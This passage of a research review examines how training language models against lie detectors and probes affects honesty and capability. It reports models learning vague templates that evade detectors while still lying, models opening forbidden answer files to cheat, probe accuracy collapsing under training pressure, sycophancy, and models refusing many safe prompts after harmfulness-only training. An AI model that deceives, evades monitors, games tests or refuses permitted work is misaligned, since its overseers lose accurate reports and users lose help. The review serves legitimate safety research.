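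A developer might avoid much of that loss by using DPO only for the honesty data and keeping on-policy training for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But the order of the stages would then matter, since training on one set of tasks can make a model worse at another.

### Hedging and abstention

A vague answer makes few claims, so a detector has little to flag. Suppose each flag subtracts 2 points from the reward and the detector wrongly flags 10% of definite true answers. A definite true answer then loses 0.2 points on average, while a vague answer that never triggers the detector loses nothing. The model therefore gets more reward for being vague unless the definite answer's task reward is at least 0.2 points higher. At a false positive rate of 50%, it would have to be at least 1 point higher.

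Cundy and Gleave tried their detector on a prompt about a virtual museum. The AI guide has been told in its instructions that an exhibit on a company's environmental record is fabricated, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The detector gave a false "yes" a score above 0.9999. It gave "Honestly, I'm not sure" about 0.00002, although the researchers would class that answer as false because the guide had the information.

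That reply was a single hand-written example, unlike anything in the detector's training data, but reinforcement learning also produced a similar style. With $\beta$ at 0.001 and a detector that missed about 30% of lies, the model's responses all followed a template: they began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then referred loosely to something in the prompt. At such low values of $\beta$, most responses were undetected lies, and the model had become harder to catch and less informative without becoming more honest.

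Truthful models can also develop odd phrasing. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their smallest Qwen model opened nearly every response with "Unfortunately", often before a truthful answer. The reward model had apparently learned to favour that wording regardless of content. The pattern was much milder in the Llama models, which tended to begin with "Certainly" and end with a stock offer of more information.

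Over-hedging is harmful when the model could have answered correctly, so the developer needs to know when it could. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that a model can retain information about which questions it can answer even after it stops acting on that information. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a model made up answers to questions beyond its knowledge. Probes could still distinguish the questions it could answer from those it could not, and training on honesty examples restored much of the lost honesty within 60 updates.

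If so, a developer could encourage "I don't know" only on questions the model cannot answer, and might need only brief training, which would leave other skills less time to deteriorate. That experiment used honesty examples rather than a lie detector's penalties, so the result may not carry over. Neither SOLiD study counted how often its models withheld an answer they could have given, and the size of this loss is unknown.

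### Fiction, games and assigned arguments

A model has to produce statements it internally represents as false when it writes a villain's alibi, bluffs at poker or argues a side the user has assigned. These statements deceive nobody against their wishes, and a model that refused to make them would be less useful. A detector that responds only to falsehood would flag all three.

The usual training data makes this mistake more likely. Researchers often collect lies by asking a model to play a part or instructing it to deceive, so the detector may learn to treat role-play as evidence of lying. Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it, and a murderer's alibi in a detective story could meet that definition. When they rewrote the museum guide's lie as a rhyming poem, the detector still scored it above 0.9999. That high score was correct because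 the visitor had asked a factual question, but it also means that writing fiction as verse or dialogue would not be enough to keep the detector from flagging it.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) contains a small example of this loss. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for an untruthful answer about who Jeff Bezos is, and it described him as a line cook from New Orleans. They then disabled 20 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Given the same request, the model correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. The researchers count this as successfully preventing a lie, but it also means the model would fail to follow instructions when a user wanted a joke biography.

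In another experiment, the model played a salesperson talking to a simulated buyer. Steering it towards honesty, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it ran, generally lowered its sales score. This is a loss of capability only if the model got worse at honest persuasion, because a developer should want to lose any sales that depended on false claims. The steered model also sold more than one made equally honest by prompting.

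Huan and colleagues could steer white lies and malicious lies separately, which suggests that a detector could learn to treat them differently. A developer could include stories, bluffs and assigned arguments in the detector's training data and label them as acceptable. The labels would have to depend on whether the response misleads someone who expects the truth, which can be hard to judge from text alone. For example, a user might ask for a fictional news report and then publish it as real.

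Huan and colleagues modified the model as it ran instead of training it, so their results show only which capabilities could be lost. The SOLiD studies did not test storytelling, games or debate, and they do not estimate how much capability is lost through training.

### Labels and computing time

Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the number of expert labels that SOLiD needs:

$m = \dfrac{n}{f} + N\,[\mathrm{TPR}\cdot f + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-f)]$

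Here $n$ is the number of lies needed to train the detector, $f$ is the share of responses that are lies, and $N$ is the number of responses to label. The first term is the effort needed to find the training lies, and the second is the effort needed to check the responses the detector flags.

When lies are rare, finding them can take up most of the budget. If training the detector requires 300 lies and 2% of responses are lies, experts have to check about 15,000 responses first. For the dataset of 10,000 in the earlier example, it would be cheaper to have experts label everything. The method saves money on larger datasets. Cundy and Gleave reached a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5% with a small detector of this kind. With 120,000 responses, checking the ones it flags would take another 7,800 labels, for a total of 22,800, or 19% of the cost of checking every response.

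They point out that a less accurate detector can therefore be the economical choice, because it needs fewer examples. But a lower TPR also makes the model more likely to learn to lie undetected. Automatic rejection eliminates the second term, which saved 48,600 labels in one of their typical setups.

The detector itself needs little computing time. A GRPO experiment took about 16 hours on two H100 processors, of which collecting the activations for the detector took roughly one, the reward model four and the reinforcement learning ten. A DPO experiment, which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, took six hours. Developing the method took about 15,000 processor-hours, compared with 2,800 for the final experiments. If a developer has a fixed budget, using these hours and labels for lie-detector training makes the model less capable if they would otherwise have gone into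 teaching it mathematics or code.

### What benchmarks have measured

Researchers were measuring alignment taxes, the capabilities a model loses when it is aligned, before anyone trained language models with lie detectors. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested a prompt that lowered scores only slightly. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported larger drops after GPT-3 was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Its scores fell on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training recovered much of the loss and worked better than raising the KL coefficient.

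Developers still mix alignment with other training to limit such losses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, tool use and alignment in one stage of reinforcement learning because separate stages can cause a model to forget what it learned earlier. Alignment training can still reduce capability, as the lower reasoning scores in *Safety Tax* show, but the size of the loss depends partly on what else the model is trained on at the same time.

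Huan and colleagues tested how steering a model towards honesty affects its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 61.3% without steering, 59.4% with steering, and 59.7% when they doubled the steering strength. They suggest that the model may use some of the same internal mechanisms for lying as for creative or hypothetical thinking.

A simpler possible explanation is that moving the activations away from their normal values in either direction lowers the score, since steering the model towards lying lowered it even more, to 57.1%. MMLU also tests little creative thinking. And a model trained to be honest can adjust its other parameters to compensate, which a model steered during use cannot do.

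*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) ran the opposite experiment by adding small amounts of misaligned data to ordinary fine-tuning data. When only 1% of the data was misaligned, honesty fell by more than 20%, but capability scores stayed about the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores were nearly steady on four benchmarks and rose from 77.4 to 78.5 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on mathematics and programming also held steady.

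If training can make a model much less honest without lowering its scores, it may also be possible to train a model to be more honest with little loss of capability. The result also shows why developers need to measure honesty separately from capability. With 5% misaligned data, Qwen's MMLU score rose from 64.5 to 69.7. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the training had improved the model.

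## When a truthfulness signal makes a model more accurate

Training against lies can also remove honest mistakes if the detector responds to falsehood or doubt as well as to lies. This is plausible because a probe that recognises lies probably uses activations that carry information about what the model represents as true. Azaria and Mitchell used classifiers to find such information even in a model's activations for sentences it had not written.

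Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" in six samples out of ten and "Canberra" in four. A lie detector scores "Sydney" 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.2. Training the model with this score subtracted from the reward makes "Canberra" more likely, even though nobody has looked up the answer. If the detector scores false answers higher than true ones on most questions, training makes the model more accurate.

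A model's activations can contain more information than its text about whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Prasad and colleagues had a model write 256 possible repairs for each of its false claims. Choosing among the repairs with probes on the model's activations worked nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing with grades that the same model wrote.

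### Expressing, withholding and learning

A model can make fewer factual errors by stating facts it has already learned but often fails to state, by withholding claims it represents as doubtful, or by learning something new.

A probe can help a model express what it knows only if the right answer appears at least occasionally among the model's samples and the activations mark it as more likely to be true than the alternatives. Both conditions often seem to hold. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled several answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B before training it and took the most common one. With more samples, accuracy rose and wrong answers became rarer, so the model had information that a single answer often didn't reflect.

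Theory also gives a reason to expect that models know more than they express. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pretrained model's error rate in producing valid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying given statements as valid or invalid. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that plausible errors far outnumber valid answers. If recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, a probe can use the model's judgement of answers to train it to produce more accurate ones.

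Withholding requires that "I don't know" sometimes earn more than a guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and an abstention earns 0. An answer that has probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$p - (1-p)L$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. A calibrated probe can estimate $p$, and the developer sets the model's caution by choosing $L$.

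A probe can add very little new knowledge to a model. If somebody's birthday appeared once or never in the training data, the model's activations may not distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A penalty based on the probe can then push the model from one wrong date to another, or teach it to abstain, but it cannot supply the right date. This affects many facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

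New facts have to come from outside the model, for example from retrieved documents or from a grader who has the answers. The labels used to train a probe also come from outside, but a small probe cannot store thousands of facts and mostly learns which activations accompany false statements. It is less clear whether the model can gain new skills this way. If rereading a document or checking a sum leads to answers that score well, training will reinforce those habits, and the model may then solve problems it used to get wrong.

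### What counts as a gain

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 factual questions, 600 correctly and 400 incorrectly. One kind of training turns it into Model A, which abstains on 300 of the questions, and another turns it into Model B, which answers every question and is right more often.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
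|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 200 | −600 |
| Model A | 580 | 120 | 300 | 580 | 460 | 220 |
| Model B | 680 | 320 | 0 | 680 | 360 | −280 |

B is more accurate, at 68% against 58%. If each wrong answer loses a point, A scores 460 and B scores 360. If each loses half a point, both score 520. A's accuracy is two points below the original model's, which is an alignment tax, but A scores higher than the original when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.07 points. Whether A's training "added capability" therefore depends on the scoring rule.

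Most benchmarks favour models that guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. A guess can only help a model's score under right-or-wrong marking, so developers who select models by these scores will tend to select ones that guess.

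OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

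Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple filter appears to help. A model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the average score per question from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and abstentions rose from 1% to 30%, which is close to the invented Model A. Accuracy also fell and the penalised score also rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

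The filter did not change what any of these models knew. A developer can test whether the same is true of a model that training has made more cautious by telling it how answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question, for instance that only right answers earn credit and the model should make its best guess. If Model A returns to 600 right answers under that instruction, its training has changed when it answers without reducing its knowledge. If it stays at 580, it has either lost some knowledge or become unable to stop abstaining.

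Telling a model the scoring rule does not fix poor judgement about when to answer. With penalties of 3 and 9 points written into the questions, all four models scored below zero without the filter, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Rewarding a hallucination probe

Researchers used truthfulness signals to make models more accurate before anyone used probes as rewards. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023) used probes to find attention heads whose activations separated true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations as the model generated its answers. This made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful without retraining the model. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) ranked a model's own responses by how factual they were, using either reference texts or the model's confidence, and trained the model on the rankings with DPO. The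 trained model made fewer errors in biographies and medical answers.

Shifting a model's activations does not always correct its errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations but that steering the model produced no measurable correction. A probe can therefore detect errors even if steering along its direction does not fix them, which is one reason to use its score in a reward instead.

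Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with Gemma 3 12B. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, extracted the checkable claims from Gemma's answers and searched the web to label each one as supported or hallucinated. They trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate the probability that a claim was hallucinated. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data.

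The model could then retract or correct the flagged claims, and separate reward probes graded the results. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Training ran for 360 steps.

The paper's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but the trained model achieves only part of this by itself. The reduction has three components:

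- Ten percentage points come from the model's ordinary answers, with no probes running.
- Thirty-five points come from inserting the repairs into an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
- Thirteen points come from the repairs themselves, with the model generating 32 attempts at each one and the reward probes picking the best.

The last two components need the probes whenever the model is in use, and they do not depend entirely on the training. Running the monitoring probes on the original model and inserting that model's own repairs reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The ten points are therefore the most relevant figure for a developer interested in what training does to the model.

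The trained model achieved the ten-point reduction while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before training, an average of 63.4 against 63.6. It might have stated more of what it already knew, or replaced risky claims with safer ones, such as a decade instead of a year. It probably didn't lose much detail, since Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons under a rubric that included specificity and completeness. With repairs inserted, the average number of claims fell to 59.1, so withholding claims contributed to the larger reduction.

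The repairs also show that retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. Of all its hallucinations, it corrected about 12% and properly retracted about 20%, even though the training had favoured corrections.

Nine of ten general capability benchmarks moved by a point or less, including GSM8K, which rose from 72.3 to 73.0, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. That drop deserves more attention, although Goodfire summarises the method as reducing hallucinations without off-target effects. If the evaluation covered all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, sampling error would rarely produce a two-point difference. The evaluation compared the trained model with the original, not with a control run, so the drop could come from reinforcement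 learning in general rather than from the probes.

The stable score on the MATH benchmark is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model kept its mathematical ability. The original model scored 23.3 in this evaluation, while its developers had reported 83.8. Because the test set-up brought out so little of the model's ability, it could easily miss a loss.

The probes' main advantage over an outside grader is that they are cheaper. The researchers spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. However, an outside grader could in principle teach the model facts it doesn't represent at all, which the probes could not.

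### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues used graded answers instead of a probe, and measured how accuracy changes when abstaining brings a higher reward than guessing wrongly. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The control run also gives −1 for an abstention, so it rewards accuracy alone.

Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question under GRPO: one right, six wrong and one abstention. The group's average reward is about −0.63, which is below the reward for abstaining, so training makes abstention more likely. With five right, two wrong and one abstention, the average is about 0.38, which is above the reward for abstaining, so training makes abstention less likely. The model learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. In the control run, wrong answers and abstentions always get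 the same reward, so the model has no reason to prefer abstaining.

The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three others. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory: control run | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
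| From memory: TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: control run | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents: TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered from memory, TruthRL removed more than half of its errors but did not increase the number of right answers. With documents, its accuracy rose by 6.7 points, probably because it had become better at using them. That is a capability gain over the original model, but the control run gained more than twice as much and ended 7.8 points more accurate than TruthRL. If each wrong answer loses a point, TruthRL scores far higher than both the original model and the control run.

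Qwen2.5-7B did not show the accuracy gain. Its average accuracy fell from 38.6% to 37.6% when it answered with documents and from 22.7% to 18.6% when it answered from memory. But its wrong answers from memory also fell, from 61.4% to 12.9%, so it avoided about 12 errors for every right answer it lost.

Changing the reward for abstention moves the model along this trade-off. On CRAG with documents, when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions and its accuracy was 57.7%. Raising the reward to 0 increased abstention to 24.0% and lowered accuracy to 56.6%, so errors fell by 7.5 percentage points and accuracy by about one. Raising it again to 0.5 increased abstention to 33.7% and lowered accuracy to 50.5%, so errors fell by another 3.6 percentage points and accuracy by another six.

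TruthRL made the model more cautious, but accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K still rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A cruder method fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to any training question that it had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%. Its score would suggest an almost complete loss of mathematical ability, but the model may still have been able to solve many of the problems.

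Reinforcement learning can lead to a similar state. Once a model abstains in every sample for a question, all the rewards in the group are equal, so nothing pushes it back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats this kind of collapse as a specific risk of penalising errors.

Later work tries to reduce the loss of accuracy. *KARL* (2026) criticises TruthRL and similar methods for making models refuse too often and lowering their overall accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstention can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

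*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. Abstaining earns 0.2 if the model's estimated chance of success is 80%, and 0.8 if it is 20%. The method lowers this reward when the model abstains too often across a batch of questions. A calibrated probe could supply the estimates, but these experiments do not show how it would perform under training pressure.

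### From hallucination probes to lie detectors

Hallucination probes and deception probes have different targets. If a model makes up a birthday because it hasn't learned the real one, a hallucination probe should flag the date, but a deception probe should flag it only if the model represents the date as false. If a model has learned the right answer but agrees with a user's wrong one, both probes should flag the response. The results on hallucination therefore apply to lie detectors only to the extent that real detectors flag hallucinations as well as lies.

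*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier deception benchmarks often conflate a lack of knowledge with active deception, so a probe trained on such data may partly detect ignorance. In the SOLiD experiments, by contrast, the lies in the detector's training data contradicted the conversation itself, so the detector could succeed without any signal for factual errors about the wider world.

The closest evidence that signals for falsehood and for lying overlap comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true from false statements of five types, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others. They also worked on most existing tests of deception, in which the model, for example, lies about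 insider trading or deliberately underperforms.

The overlap disappeared for lies told to please the user. The researchers first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then added a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched its answer to agree. Probes for factual truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, barely above chance. Probes trained on such lies also failed to identify false statements of fact, so a developer who used one to penalise flattery should not expect fewer factual errors.

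Ordinary assistant training may be partly responsible. Factual probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on each, so a developer could build a detector that covers factual falsehood and flattery. That detector would be a truth probe as much as a lie detector, and would be more likely to affect accuracy. Ying and colleagues did not test hallucinations, where the model may have no belief that contradicts its statement.

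"Hallucination" and "deception" each cover a range of behaviors. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that hallucination probes trained on some tasks did not transfer to another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for different types of deception and found that their scores fell into five clusters. The overlap between one hallucination probe and one deception probe would therefore be weak evidence about other pairs.

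Signals of what a model knows can help to detect false claims of ignorance directly. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) measures a model's activations while it denies knowing the answer to a question. It detects lies using the difference between the average activations on questions that the model can answer and on questions that nobody can answer. Such a detector could be useful alongside rewards for abstention, because training could use it to penalise a model for claiming ignorance to avoid the risk of an error.

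*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Galeone et al., 2026) found that the direction in a model's activations that represented its knowledge of a subject was orthogonal to its refusal to answer questions about that subject. Training would have to teach such a model to abstain when in doubt, and a penalty for lies alone may not do that.

The example of 1,000 questions shows how much the result depends on the overlap. Suppose that 80 of the original 400 wrong answers were lies and the other 320 were honest mistakes. A perfect lie detector that ignored honest mistakes could turn the original model into Model B, with 680 right and 320 wrong, just by making it say what it already knew. If the detector also flagged 30% of the honest mistakes and the model learned to abstain on those 96 questions, it would have 680 right and 224 wrong. With a one-point penalty for errors, its score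 would rise from 360 to 456, almost as high as Model A's. But if false positives also made it abstain on 5% of the questions it would have got right, its score would fall to 422.

The SOLiD studies do not report how often their detectors flag honest mistakes. A developer could check this before any training by running a lie detector on claims that a search-based grader has already labelled and counting how many of the unsupported ones the detector flags. Goodfire used such a grader to label claims for its hallucination probes.

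## Penalising cheating, flattery and concealment: effects on task performance

A model can behave dishonestly without stating anything false. It can overwrite the tests that grade its code, praise a weak poem because the user likes it, or fail to report that it broke a rule. Developers can penalise this behaviour with the same kinds of probes and judges they use to detect lies. But cheating raises scores, so a model that stops cheating can score lower even if it has become more skilled.

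### What a falling score can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming problems and a model can open a file containing the answers, though its instructions forbid it. A developer trains one copy of the model on similar problems with a penalty for cheating, and trains a second copy without the penalty as a control. The numbers below are invented.

| | Solved honestly | Solved by cheating | Failed | Benchmark score | Score with the file deleted |
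|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 62 |
| Control run | 5 | 94 | 1 | 99 | 58 |
| With the penalty | 68 | 2 | 30 | 70 | 69 |

The model trained with the penalty gained skill. With the file deleted, it scores 7 points higher than the original and 11 points higher than the control run. Its benchmark score is 10 points below the original's and 29 points below the control run's, which could be mistaken for a large alignment tax.

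Counting honest solutions would overstate that gain. The number of honest solutions rose by 18, but the score with the file deleted rose by only 7, because the original model could have solved 12 of the 30 problems it cheated on without cheating. A developer who wants to measure how training changed a model's skill has to test the model where it cannot cheat.

Current models cheat often enough that penalising it could affect their task performance. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These figures don't show how much of a model's score on other benchmarks comes from cheating. The researchers first noticed the problem in their benchmark of freelance work, where an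 agent might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator.

### Penalising a forbidden shortcut

Fel and colleagues ran an experiment much like the invented one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The target itself was in a separate file, which they instructed the model not to open.

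A correct solution earned 1 point on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth, and a failure earned nothing. The model could get full marks by opening the file, or honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

The researchers obtained a cheating score from the model's activations in two ways. One was a probe trained on examples of the original model opening permitted and forbidden files. The other used the difference between average activations on honest and cheating solutions to ordinary software tasks. Those solutions came from Goodfire's earlier study on detecting cheating, *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations* (Bergen et al., 2026), and did not include Countdown puzzles.

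The penalty depended on how a response's probe score compared with the scores of 31 other responses to the same puzzle. Suppose five of the 32 responses open the file and get the same high score, while the other 27 get the same low score. At full strength, the penalty subtracts about 0.93 points from each of the five and adds about 0.17 to each of the others. A model that opens the file and succeeds on its first attempt then gets 0.07 points. An honest first-attempt solution gets 1.17 and an honest failure gets 0.17, so cheating is worth less than failing honestly.

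The penalty shrank when the task rewards within a group were close together and disappeared when they were equal. Once the model solved a puzzle on the first attempt in all 32 responses, a false positive could no longer penalise an honest solution. But the penalty would also disappear if all 32 responses succeeded by opening the file, so it had to discourage cheating before every response cheated.

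Under ordinary training, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Penalising a random direction in the activations made no difference. With the probe-based penalties, cheating almost disappeared within about ten updates, and the model ended up solving 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

Part of this improvement may have little to do with arithmetic, since the model could learn where in the range the target always was. A test on chess puzzles, which were not in the training, is a better measure of skill. The model again had access to a forbidden file with the solution.

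| | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty computed from the model's own activations | 0.4% at most | 48–60% |
| Penalty computed by a separate, frozen 35-billion-parameter model | 0.4% at most | 71% |

The original model left the file closed in 70% of episodes and solved 26% of all the puzzles honestly, so it succeeded about 37% of the time when it did not cheat. If it would have done equally well on the other puzzles, removing the cheating alone would have raised its honest success rate to 37%, and the remaining 11 to 34 points of the gain would be a real improvement. Practice with Countdown may have taught the model to work more effectively with files and repeated attempts. However, the 37% is only a rough baseline, because the model may have opened the file mainly on puzzles it found hard.

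After ordinary training, the model opened the file in nearly every episode, so it had almost no chance to solve a puzzle honestly. The 1% figure is therefore not evidence that it forgot how to play chess. Testing all the models with the file deleted would show whether they had lost the skill or were not using it. A Countdown training run without the file would show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from ordinary practice.

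Removing cheating responses from training was less reliable than penalising them, and prevented cheating in only one of three runs. Removing a response only stops it from earning reward, whereas a penalty actively makes it less likely. *Steering RL Training* compares the same two approaches on the kind of coding task that Wong and colleagues used. Without intervention, the model learned to cheat in every observed run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and then cheated 79% of the time in evaluation.

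A probe isn't necessary for detecting a cheat that leaves an obvious trace. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt. A linear probe detected this almost perfectly, but so did a simple check of the text. The Countdown environment could likewise have penalised the model whenever it opened the file, without any false positives. Probes would be more useful against cheating that leaves no such trace, which the Countdown experiment did not test.

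For that kind of cheating, the developer also needs to know how much the probe penalises honest work. It makes sense to measure this penalty late in training, as *hacktrace* does, because a probe that rarely flags honest solutions at the start may flag them more often as training goes on.

In the Countdown experiment, the researchers measured cheating by counting how often the model opened the file, so the model could not hide it from them by evading the probe. When the probe's score was attached, so that training could adjust the activations behind it, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, compared with 87–90% under the other methods, but cheating still decreased. The collapse that Yeung and Ramaswamy reported also happened on Countdown puzzles, but they used much smaller models and rewarded correctness instead of penalising cheating.

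Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the success of such methods. Booth also reports that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The company expects larger models to represent concepts more clearly, which would make probes more accurate. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its use will depend partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns.

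Countdown also had an exact task reward, which kept the model solving puzzles. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, the whole reward came from a harmfulness score, and the only other restraint was a KL penalty. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that had been modified to stop it refusing requests. The best checkpoints cut the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01 and kept at least 98% of the original models' utility score, but they refused 14–20% of safe prompts, up from 2% before training. After much longer training, the two models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts, and their replies to harmful ones had become long moralising passages or strings of refusals.

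The result suggests that a developer should not use a detector as the only source of reward, because the model can earn that reward by becoming less useful. The utility score alone would not have revealed this loss of usefulness. However, harmfulness is a different target from dishonesty, and each setting had only one run.

### Reducing flattery

Papadatos and Freedman's probe estimated how sycophantic a response was from the activations of the reward model that was judging it. To test the penalty, they asked OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems. The prompt said that the user liked the poem, said that the user disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged whether the comment was more positive when the user liked the poem and less positive when the user disliked it.

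Choosing from more responses made the comments more sycophantic under the ordinary reward from the reward model UltraRM, but less sycophantic when the penalty was added. With a different reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy fell even without the penalty, and fell further with it. The benefit of such a penalty therefore depends on what the original reward encourages.

Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became better or worse, and left the trade-off between control and performance to future work. Their measure of sycophancy does not capture quality, because a model that gave the same bland comment on every poem would score as perfectly non-sycophantic. The penalty may even encourage bland comments and discourage strong praise of an excellent poem, because the poem comments labelled non-sycophantic in the probe's training data were the more neutral ones.

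When the researchers trained the probe only on matters of opinion, it learned to flag any agreement with the user, so the penalty would have discouraged a model from agreeing that the earth is round. To avoid this more serious problem, they added questions with correct answers and labelled a response as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong. They also kept only questions that a Llama 2 model had answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so that mistakes due to ignorance wouldn't be counted as flattery.

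Fel and colleagues also measured capability when they reduced sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. They measured sycophancy by asking the model multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answer was wrong and counting how often it changed its answer. OLMo's preference training with DPO improves its benchmark scores but also makes it change its answer more often when challenged. Fel and colleagues wanted to keep the higher scores without the extra sycophancy.

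An AI judge classified fewer than 1% of the training responses as sycophantic, so a detector that scores individual responses had almost nothing to flag. More of the sycophantic responses were rejected than preferred. Most of the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic in conversation. Training on the contrast between the two models may therefore teach sycophancy even when the individual responses contain no flattery.

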